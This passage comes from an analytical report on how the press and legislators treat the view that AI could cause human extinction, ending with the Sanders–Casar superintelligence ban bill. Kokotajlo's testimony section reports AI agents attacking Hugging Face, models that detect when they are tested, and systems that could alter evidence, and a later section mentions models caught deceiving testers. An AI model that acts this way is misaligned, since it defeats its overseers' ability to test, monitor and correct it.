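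### What experiments show about radical flanks

The best-known experiments on the subject are two that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022, one on animal rights and the other on climate change, with 2,772 online participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics such as destroying property.

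Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so people identified with them more. Radical aims did not produce this effect.

That last result is awkward for MIRI, which has radical aims but conventional tactics. If it carries over to AI, MIRI's demand for a halt won't make the Future of Life Institute look more reasonable by comparison. MIRI also hopes to make a halt a normal subject of discussion, which could take years. The experiments measured only people's opinions shortly after they read a few paragraphs, so the results don't show whether MIRI will succeed in this.

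Markus Ostarek and co-authors (2024) studied real protests and found a smaller effect in the same direction. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate conference opened the same week, so people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both.

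In six earlier experiments, however, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them. Together, the studies suggest that Stop AI's blockades may make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI slightly more popular.

Even this is uncertain for AI, because the contrast works only if people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, whereas most voters have probably never heard of PauseAI, let alone learned how it differs from Stop AI. Someone who first hears of both in a report about a petrol bomb may reject the whole movement. Legislators and their staff can distinguish the groups more easily, because the groups keep asking them for meetings, but none of these studies tested legislators.

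## How the news media represent the view

Most of what voters know about these organisations comes from the news, because few will meet anyone from PauseAI or read MIRI's draft treaty. Journalists can treat a minority view badly in five ways.

The simplest way for journalists to misrepresent the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction is to leave it out, so that readers never learn that anyone holds it. They can also ridicule it, making it sound silly without explaining what is wrong with it. They can profile someone who holds it and say a lot about their habits but little about their reasons. They can create false balance by presenting two sides as equals when the evidence or expert support is lopsided. And they can amplify the view by giving it far more space than its support justifies, perhaps because warnings of extinction attract readers.

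A newspaper can give a view a lot of coverage while mocking it. Supporters tend to notice the ridicule and critics the amount of coverage, and both can be right. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to dismissive coverage, takes issue with a 2023 *Washington Post* article about elite universities "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The *Post* called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The risk is hypothetical, but so is full-scale nuclear war. The comparison to religion describes the believers but gives no reason to think they are wrong. A reporter can fairly quote a rude critic if the article also gives the critic's reasons.

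### Balance when experts agree, and when they don't

The best-known study of false balance is about climate change. For *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) read a sample of 636 of the 3,543 news stories about global warming they found in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were causing the warming. In 53% of those, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The coverage differed significantly from the scientific consensus in every year from 1990 onwards.

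The reporters may not have doubted the science. Few have the time or training to check a scientific claim, so they quote both sides. The habit later faded, at least in coverage of climate change. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) studied 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% described the human contribution to climate change accurately and only 6% gave the two views equal weight. The sample included letters and editorials, which the earlier study had left out, so the 6% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure, but the difference is large.

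Both studies measured the press against a consensus. McAllister and colleagues chose human-caused warming because experts agree about it, and cite research that puts the agreement at 97%. There is no similar consensus about extinction from AI. If a broadcaster invited twenty AI researchers in the proportions of Katja Grace's 2024 survey, about ten would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10%, five between 10% and 25%, and five at 25% or more. No two guests can represent that group. A debate between Nate Soares, who puts the chance above 50%, and Jensen Huang, who puts it at zero, would look balanced but leave out the typical researcher, whose answer was 10%.

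Reporters can't yet say which guest is right about the probability of extinction from AI, because there is no outcome to compare it with, whereas climate reporters could compare a sceptic's claims with the temperature record. They can still check other claims, such as how many researchers share a guest's opinion, what a company promised, or whether its AI agents really broke into another company's computers.

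False balance applies to some claims about AI. Most of the researchers Field surveyed thought catastrophic risks deserved concern, so a story that treats "some experts are worried" and "no serious person is worried" as equally plausible gets the facts wrong. Whether governments should halt AI development is a policy question. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, criticised the climate study for confusing what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The criticism is sound, and it matters more for AI. A halt would trade possible cures and wealth for safety, and AI researchers have no special authority on how much of those benefits safety is worth, so it is fair to give both sides equal time, as with other political questions.

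Equal time can still favour one side, because new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, as Boykoff and Boykoff remark in a footnote. In a five-minute segment, Soares has to explain five steps, while his opponent need only say that the argument sounds like science fiction. The format can also put the opponent at a disadvantage, since "everyone will die" takes two seconds to say and the opponent needs most of the segment to explain why gradient descent may not resemble evolution.

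### How much of the coverage is about extinction

The largest count of news coverage suggests that the press gave considerable attention to AI topics other than extinction, at least up to 2024, though critics sometimes write as though extinction dominated coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or danger from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

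| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Invasion of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual abuse images, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | The end of humanity, loss of control | 7.2% |
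| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 7% of those that reported harms and just under 3% of all the articles collected. Societal harms appeared seven times as often. Of the harms listed, the press arguably neglected only those to the environment.

These figures are rough. In some categories, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels disagreed with the human annotators' labels. The team could download only about a quarter of the articles it tried to, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. The count also pools nearly three years, so extinction stories could have dominated the news for a few weeks in the spring of 2023, when the open letters appeared, and still come to 7% overall. It does not distinguish a front-page story from a passing mention in the last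 paragraph.

Outlets on the political right covered existential risk somewhat more than those on the left, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, sorted 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets by the outlet's political leaning. When right-wing outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about systems that don't work well enough, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break.

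A much smaller study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), had people rather than a model read 74 Swedish articles published after ChatGPT's release. Sixteen were mainly about ethics, ten about regulation and nine about risk. The risk group included warnings of extinction, so at most about 12% of the articles were mainly about extinction.

The tone of coverage became more negative after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) searched articles for language that conveys danger and found it in 44.8% of those published afterwards, up from 37.7%. Language of warning became three times as common. But ordinary words such as "risk" and "safe" could count, so the rise may reflect stories about exam cheating as much as stories about extinction. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch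 *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between 2020 and 2023 was more critical than people had assumed.

By 2024, the pace of AI development had become a standard subject of debate. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. Whether to slow AI down or speed it up was central to one of the three main debates they identified.

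All these collections end by 2024, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the break-ins of 2026, and the evidence for the later period is more anecdotal. In December 2025 MIRI told donors that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. MIRI was asking for money and had an interest in showing progress, but it was probably right. By autumn 2026 Axios was writing that the extinction debate had broken "containment". The number of stories about extinction has almost certainly risen since 2024. How much their share of AI coverage has risen is less certain, because AI agents, jobs and data centres have also produced a great deal of news. Running Allaham and colleagues' method on articles from 2026 could settle this fairly easily.

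### Who gets quoted

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors examined 30 studies of AI coverage, in the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024). Most of the studies found that the press treated AI favourably and as an economic story. Nielsen concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, and that reporters often take claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, at face value.

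The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so reporters can cover the danger even if they speak only to AI companies. Such coverage publicises the danger but may leave out MIRI's remedy, a halt, which those companies don't call for. It also makes the charge that extinction talk is marketing look more plausible than it would if readers heard more often from people who want the companies to stop.

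Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that reporters seldom mention who funds "AI doomerism". It names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as the biggest funders. Reporters should disclose such funding, just as they should mention Huang's chip business whenever he says that AI is safe.

### A bestseller and a documentary

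*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, tested how the press would treat the pessimistic view in its plainest form. It reached number seven on *The New York Times*'s nonfiction bestseller list. That rank reflects one week's sales relative to other books, not whether readers agreed with the argument, and the first buyers probably included many people who already followed Yudkowsky and Soares.

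An unusual range of people endorsed the book. According to MIRI, they included the actor and television host Whoopi Goldberg, the liberal commentator Matt Yglesias, Steve Bannon, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. This range makes the book hard to dismiss as partisan and gives journalists an easy story about unlikely allies. The list is little evidence of expert opinion, because of the people named here, only Yoshua Bengio, who also praised the book, works mainly on AI.

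*The Guardian*, *The Times*, Bloomberg and *Business Insider* all reviewed or discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and *The New Yorker* put it on a list of the year's best books so far. MIRI described journalists' reactions as "often polarized", with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* is hostile but fair, because it explains what Yudkowsky and Soares believe and where she thinks they go wrong.

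*The New York Times* also ran a profile of Yudkowsky that called him a prophet of doom. A profile can reach people who would never read about instrumental convergence but will read about an odd and interesting man, and someone who asks the public to trust his judgement can hardly object when reporters examine it. The word "prophet" is less helpful because it suggests revelation, when Yudkowsky claims to have reasons. If he is wrong, it's because one of the five steps in his argument fails, and details about his life can't show which. A fair test of any profile is whether its readers can explain afterwards why its subject believes what he does.

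Long interviews served Yudkowsky and Soares better. One of them or both appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, on Sam Harris's podcast and with the video-maker Hank Green, among others, and MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views. An hour is enough time to explain all five steps. But only the host is there to challenge what the guest says, and few hosts know the technical literature well enough to raise, for instance, Mechanize's objection about the genome.

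The view reached television and film in 2026. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted a public debate on AI with Soares among the six panellists, and closed it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI lists this as a highlight. A viewer who expects a moderator to stay neutral might say Tyson amplified the view, although the five other panellists spoke before he gave his opinion.

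The documentary *The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. It sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, which the filmmakers say is more than the average documentary sells in its whole run. That is still a small audience for a political campaign, since at most about one in 3,300 American adults saw the film in that time. MIRI admitted that it "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass", and hoped for more viewers once it was streaming on Peacock. The book's interviews, which were free to watch, had already reached a far larger audience.

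### "Doomer" and "AI safety advocate"

Reporters need a short name for people who hold the pessimistic view, and the two common ones both mislead.

"Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament and implies that the person has given up, but MIRI insists that people can still prevent the disaster and asks them to march in Washington. The word also doesn't distinguish someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% from someone who puts it at 95%. Campaigners have weak grounds for complaint, however, because people who talk about AI risk adopted "p(doom)" as their own slang.

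Academics use such language too. When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced a study of extinction stories on social media, she contrasted present threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed her results, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious". It is a loaded term for one of the two things she was comparing, though her results favoured the people who worry about extinction.

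"AI safety advocate" is more polite but less informative, because it covers both Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, and an Anthropic engineer who tests the next model for dangerous behaviour before the company sells it. The two disagree about whether the engineer should be doing that job. The phrase also makes opponents sound opposed to safety, when some of them, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prefer other ways of achieving it.

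A reporter can avoid both labels by stating what the person thinks or wants. "Soares, who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone and wants governments to stop its development" is longer than "doomer Nate Soares", but it gives readers a position they can agree or disagree with.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics say that warnings of extinction crowd out attention to present harms in news coverage, as well as in hearings and grants. This worry predates ChatGPT. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are so vivid, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

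In June 2023, after the open letters, the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present problems became much more prominent. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the talk of existential threat a diversion by the same people who had put money into AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems, such as biased outputs and lost privacy. An editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that such talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. The next year, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said she thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity, and that dwelling on the idea takes attention from "things that are really important right now".

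Swoboda and colleagues put the argument into premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion toward the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today.

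Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the first two effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives were prominent in the debate, but so were academics and civil society groups, many of whom had nothing to gain from self-regulation. Even if the effects were real, the conclusion wouldn't follow, since more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Swoboda's co-author at the Future of Life Institute has an interest in this answer, but the point about ChatGPT doesn't depend on that co-author's impartiality.

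If extinction stories distract the public, as critics argue, people who read them should become less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Fabrizio Gilardi was not an obvious defender of extinction stories. In 2024 he also co-wrote an article warning that dominant stories about AI can skew policy at the expense of marginalised voices, according to the Hertie School, where one of his co-authors works.

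The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

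The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
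| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harm, and most of the changes were slight increases. Whatever they had read, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

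The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three or four false positives (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The only result that clearly supports the critics is a 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

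This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about anything else. It is weaker evidence about the effect of everyday news, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, while the critics fear the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, whereas an editor with one reporter to spare has to choose between a story about superintelligence and one about biased software. Hoes was suitably cautious in her own summary, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

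Extinction stories may also compete less well for attention than the critics suppose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such stories have failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Based partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Part of their case may be out of date, because they wrote in November 2025, before the events that put extinction in the headlines in 2026. If they are right, though, the concerns Gebru and Kaltheuner raise are more likely to persuade the public than warnings of extinction.

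The more serious version of the objection concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and co-authors, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The limited evidence on funding doesn't show a decline for groups working on such harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years, and in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave another $1.1 million over two. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Both groups might have received even more without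 the open letters, but the foundation plainly did not stop funding them.

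## How legislatures and governments represent the view

Legislators can take up an organisation's view in four ways, each a greater commitment than the last. They can meet its staff or invite them to a consultation, or they can hear its evidence on the public record. One legislator can sponsor a bill containing its demand, and the whole legislature can enact that bill. Campaigners often announce the earlier stages as victories, but granting a meeting takes a politician only half an hour and carries much less political risk than sponsoring a ban, which opponents can attack at the next election.

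| Case | Date | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum | November 2023 | Received, with a written statement on the record |
| MIRI in the working groups for the EU's code of practice | 2024–2025 | Received |
| ControlAI's briefings of UK parliamentarians | From late 2024 | Received; more than 100 later gave public support |
| Bourgon before a Canadian House of Commons committee | November 2025 | Heard on the record |
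| Bernie Sanders's forum on AI | April 2026 | Received |
| Daniel Kokotajlo before a US Senate subcommittee | September 2026 | Heard on the record |
| The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence | September 2026 | Sponsored |

By December 2026 no country had enacted a halt or a ban on superintelligence.

### Meetings and consultations

Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In the autumn of 2026, he had a meeting in Washington with one representative, and others kept joining until about six members of Congress had attended. They asked him how much time was left and what they should do. Mowshowitz, who quotes the story from the magazine site Intelligencer, takes it as a sign that interest was growing fast after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. That seems right, but these are questions that people new to a subject ask, and asking them doesn't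 show that the members agreed with Soares's answers.

ControlAI has made such meetings its main work. Leticia García Martínez, one of its advisers, reported in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians since late 2024. Roughly a third were MPs, a third sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures. Most knew little about AI beyond using ChatGPT for small tasks. Staff ask for a meeting, explain the danger and invite the politician to support a short public statement. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. ControlAI also encourages voters to write to their representatives.

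The statement the legislators signed is milder than ControlAI's own demand for a prohibition. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party. The Commons has 650 members and the Lords about 800, so the signatories would make up only about 7% of Parliament even if they all sat at Westminster. Ministers also control most of the Commons timetable, and they had not introduced the promised bill when the list passed 100 names.

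MIRI's work on the EU's code of practice was more technical. The code describes how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, with comments from about a thousand participants. The final version, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. This put a concern that MIRI shares into an official document with some legal weight. But MIRI was only one of the participants, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, had been voicing the same concern for two years. The code also assumes that companies will go on building more capable models.

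Sanders's April 2026 forum is on the same level as a briefing. A senator can hold an event and invite whomever he likes, and no opponent has to attend, so a forum is better evidence of its host's interest than of the Senate's.

In September the Future of Life Institute brought legislators to its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* lists Sanders, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn among the scheduled speakers, along with Steve Bannon and the head of the largest American union federation. Blackburn has also drafted legislation, which, according to a summary from her office, includes a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. People who doubt the danger can support measuring it as easily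 as people who fear it, which helps to explain why a Republican sponsored the idea.

### What Bourgon asked the Senate for

The AI Insight Forums of 2023 were closed meetings between senators and invited guests, so the public has only Bourgon's written statement, not a transcript of what he said there. In that statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that human extinction was "the most likely outcome" if anyone developed smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He added that present systems posed no such threat, and that solving alignment might take several generations. He also mentioned that AI image generators might soon ruin his wife's business selling digital graphics.

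His proposals were less drastic than his diagnosis. He wanted a new federal office that could license frontier AI development. Until that office existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency. Congress could also clarify when AI companies were liable for harm. He also proposed more money for enforcing export controls and a registry of the location, owner and use of advanced chips.

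Bourgon's larger demand was for the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to, until scientists agreed it was safe. Members would keep frontier chips in a limited number of large, monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The proposal outlined much of what MIRI later put in its draft agreement.

A senator could accept the registry and ignore the coalition, since many people who think extinction unlikely would still like the government to know where the most powerful chips are. This makes parts of the list easier to support, but a legislator who adopts only the easy items has not adopted MIRI's view, and the senators hardly adopted even those. The roadmap that the forum's organisers published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence but did not propose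 a licensing office.

Bourgon's appearance before a Canadian House of Commons committee in November 2025 was more formal. Committee members question witnesses in public, and the exchange goes into the official record. An invitation does not commit the committee to a witness's view, since committees routinely invite witnesses who contradict one another.

### Kokotajlo's testimony

Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, testified on 30 September 2026 to a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. The Republican Josh Hawley chaired the hearing, which was about attacks by rogue AI agents. The other witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

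In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argued mainly about the automation of AI research. He said that AI systems already write almost all the code at the leading companies, and that the companies are working on automating the rest of the research process. He put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. If they do, he said, people would be like a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI's own explanations to know what was happening.

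He gave three reasons why developers will find misalignment harder to detect. AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon be poor evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. And systems that are very good at hacking could alter the evidence. He pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently had some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

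Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency and moving computing power away from AI research. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises, which he compared to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaurs that got out. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research, and he suggested reducing that to 10%.

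If these companies' total computing power stayed the same, cutting the share used for research from 50% to 10% would leave them with a fifth of the computing power they now use for research. But the total keeps growing. If it doubled every year, 10% of it would equal today's 50% after about 2.3 years (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3). A fixed share therefore delays the automation of research without stopping it.

He did not use the word "extinction" in his five minutes, and he asked for far less than MIRI does. This may have suited his audience. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought the senators took the automation of AI research very seriously and expected it to lead to less controllable systems and possibly deaths, though not necessarily the end of humanity. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal. The observer sympathised with the witnesses and came away delighted, so the account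 may be too optimistic. A single subcommittee is also a small part of Congress. Still, the chairman was a conservative Republican, which makes it harder to treat the subject as a progressive cause.

### How the Sanders–Casar bill came about

Sanders had already tried an indirect approach. On 25 March he introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would have stopped the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill cited both of the Future of Life Institute's open letters but did not include the institute's demand. The presiding officer sent it to the Commerce Committee.

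On 3 September, Bernie Sanders announced a more direct proposal with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

MIRI's clearest connection to the bill is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Mowshowitz credits with persuading Casar. Mowshowitz writes that the book prepared Casar to react to the attack on Hugging Face and to Coxon's resignation. If that order is right, Casar took the belief from the book and the events prompted him to act on it. This is Mowshowitz's account, not Casar's, and Mowshowitz presents it as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work.

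Casar's case for the bill only partly resembles the book's. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), a radio interview, he described superintelligence as an "AI superweapon", smarter than people, able to defy an order to switch off and perhaps capable of developing nuclear weapons. He compared the competition with China to a race whose finishing line is at the edge of a cliff, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with that comparison. But Casar also warns that "the wrong humans" might wield the technology, a danger that MIRI treats as secondary, and he describes what such a system could do, while MIRI argues about what it would probably do.

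Sanders too talks about a range of disasters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he compared the danger to Chernobyl and a global pandemic, and worried about democratic institutions and the financial system. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, was one of the AI company employees who endorsed the bill, and he stated the pessimistic view most plainly. He called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The two legislators have therefore sponsored a remedy close to MIRI's, though they have not quite adopted its prediction.

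### What the bill would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that meets either of two tests. The first is that it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government.

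The first test in the summary is broad enough to cover AGI as well. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Read literally, the test would have made Astra illegal to sell from the day of its release. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September with a press release that uses a narrower test. The release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains.

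The second test is close to the definition in MIRI's draft agreement, and nobody can safely check whether a system meets either one.

The bill would indefinitely ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also prohibit what Casar calls precursor characteristics, which include an AI helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people and modifying its own functions. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* adds that the bill would forbid "AI building AI".

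These prohibitions could matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because testers have already caught several models deceiving people and AI systems write much of the code for their successors. Casar assured voters that nobody was coming to take away their ChatGPT. Keeping that promise would require regulators to distinguish a model that occasionally deceives a tester from one with a prohibited capacity for deception, and a coding assistant from an automated researcher.

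The pause would stop development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had written its rules. The one-page summary does not give a threshold for "advanced", such as an amount of computing power used in training. If Congress set the threshold just above the largest existing models, companies could keep training new models of the same size, and better methods might make those considerably more capable. A threshold as low as the one in MIRI's draft agreement would stop far more development.

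The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and need the department's approval before releasing it. They would also need a federal charter and have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and premises. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

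A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its charter and have to hand its technology to the government for destruction, which Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty". He says he took the penalties from the laws against developing nuclear weapons.

The pause ends when the department is ready, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the bill could appoint officials who quickly wrote lenient rules, and the pause might last only months. One who wanted a halt could take years to staff the department. Delays also happen unintentionally. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and waited two more years for a director confirmed by the Senate.

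Roll Call said on 23 September that the bill still had no number. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sanders and Casar were still pushing it. Any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again.

### How the bill compares with MIRI's demands

| | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI |
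|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe |
| Other advanced general AI | Pause until a department has rules, then approval case by case | Halt with no fixed end date |
| Countries bound | The United States, which would seek agreements with others | The United States and China from the start, then everyone |
| Chips | Export controls | International monitoring of all but the smallest clusters |
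| Penalties | Prison, loss of charter, destruction of technology | National penalties, sanctions and, in the last resort, force |

On paper, Sanders and Casar's bill is stricter than MIRI's position in one respect, because it would permanently ban superintelligence, which MIRI wants humanity to build one day. This difference matters little in practice, because a later Congress could repeal the ban if scientists solved alignment.

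The bill's treatment of AI just short of superintelligence matters more. Companies could return to building more capable systems as soon as the department had approved their plans. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get no second try, and that nobody can tell in advance which system will be the fatal one. Someone who accepts that argument would not trust officials to approve each step towards a threshold that nobody can measure. But case-by-case approval, with the ban as a safeguard, could seem right to people who expect developers to learn from intermediate systems.

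The bill would also have the United States stop first. MIRI's Bourgon said in 2023 that countries must coordinate if they are to pause AI "without just driving AI development to foreign competitors", and MIRI's plan depends on China stopping at the same time. Casar also wants a treaty with China, but he would not wait for one before stopping.

Two milder bipartisan bills resemble the interim measures Bourgon called for. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. This requirement is much narrower than MIRI's similarly named "off switch", which governments would control.

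### The case against the bill

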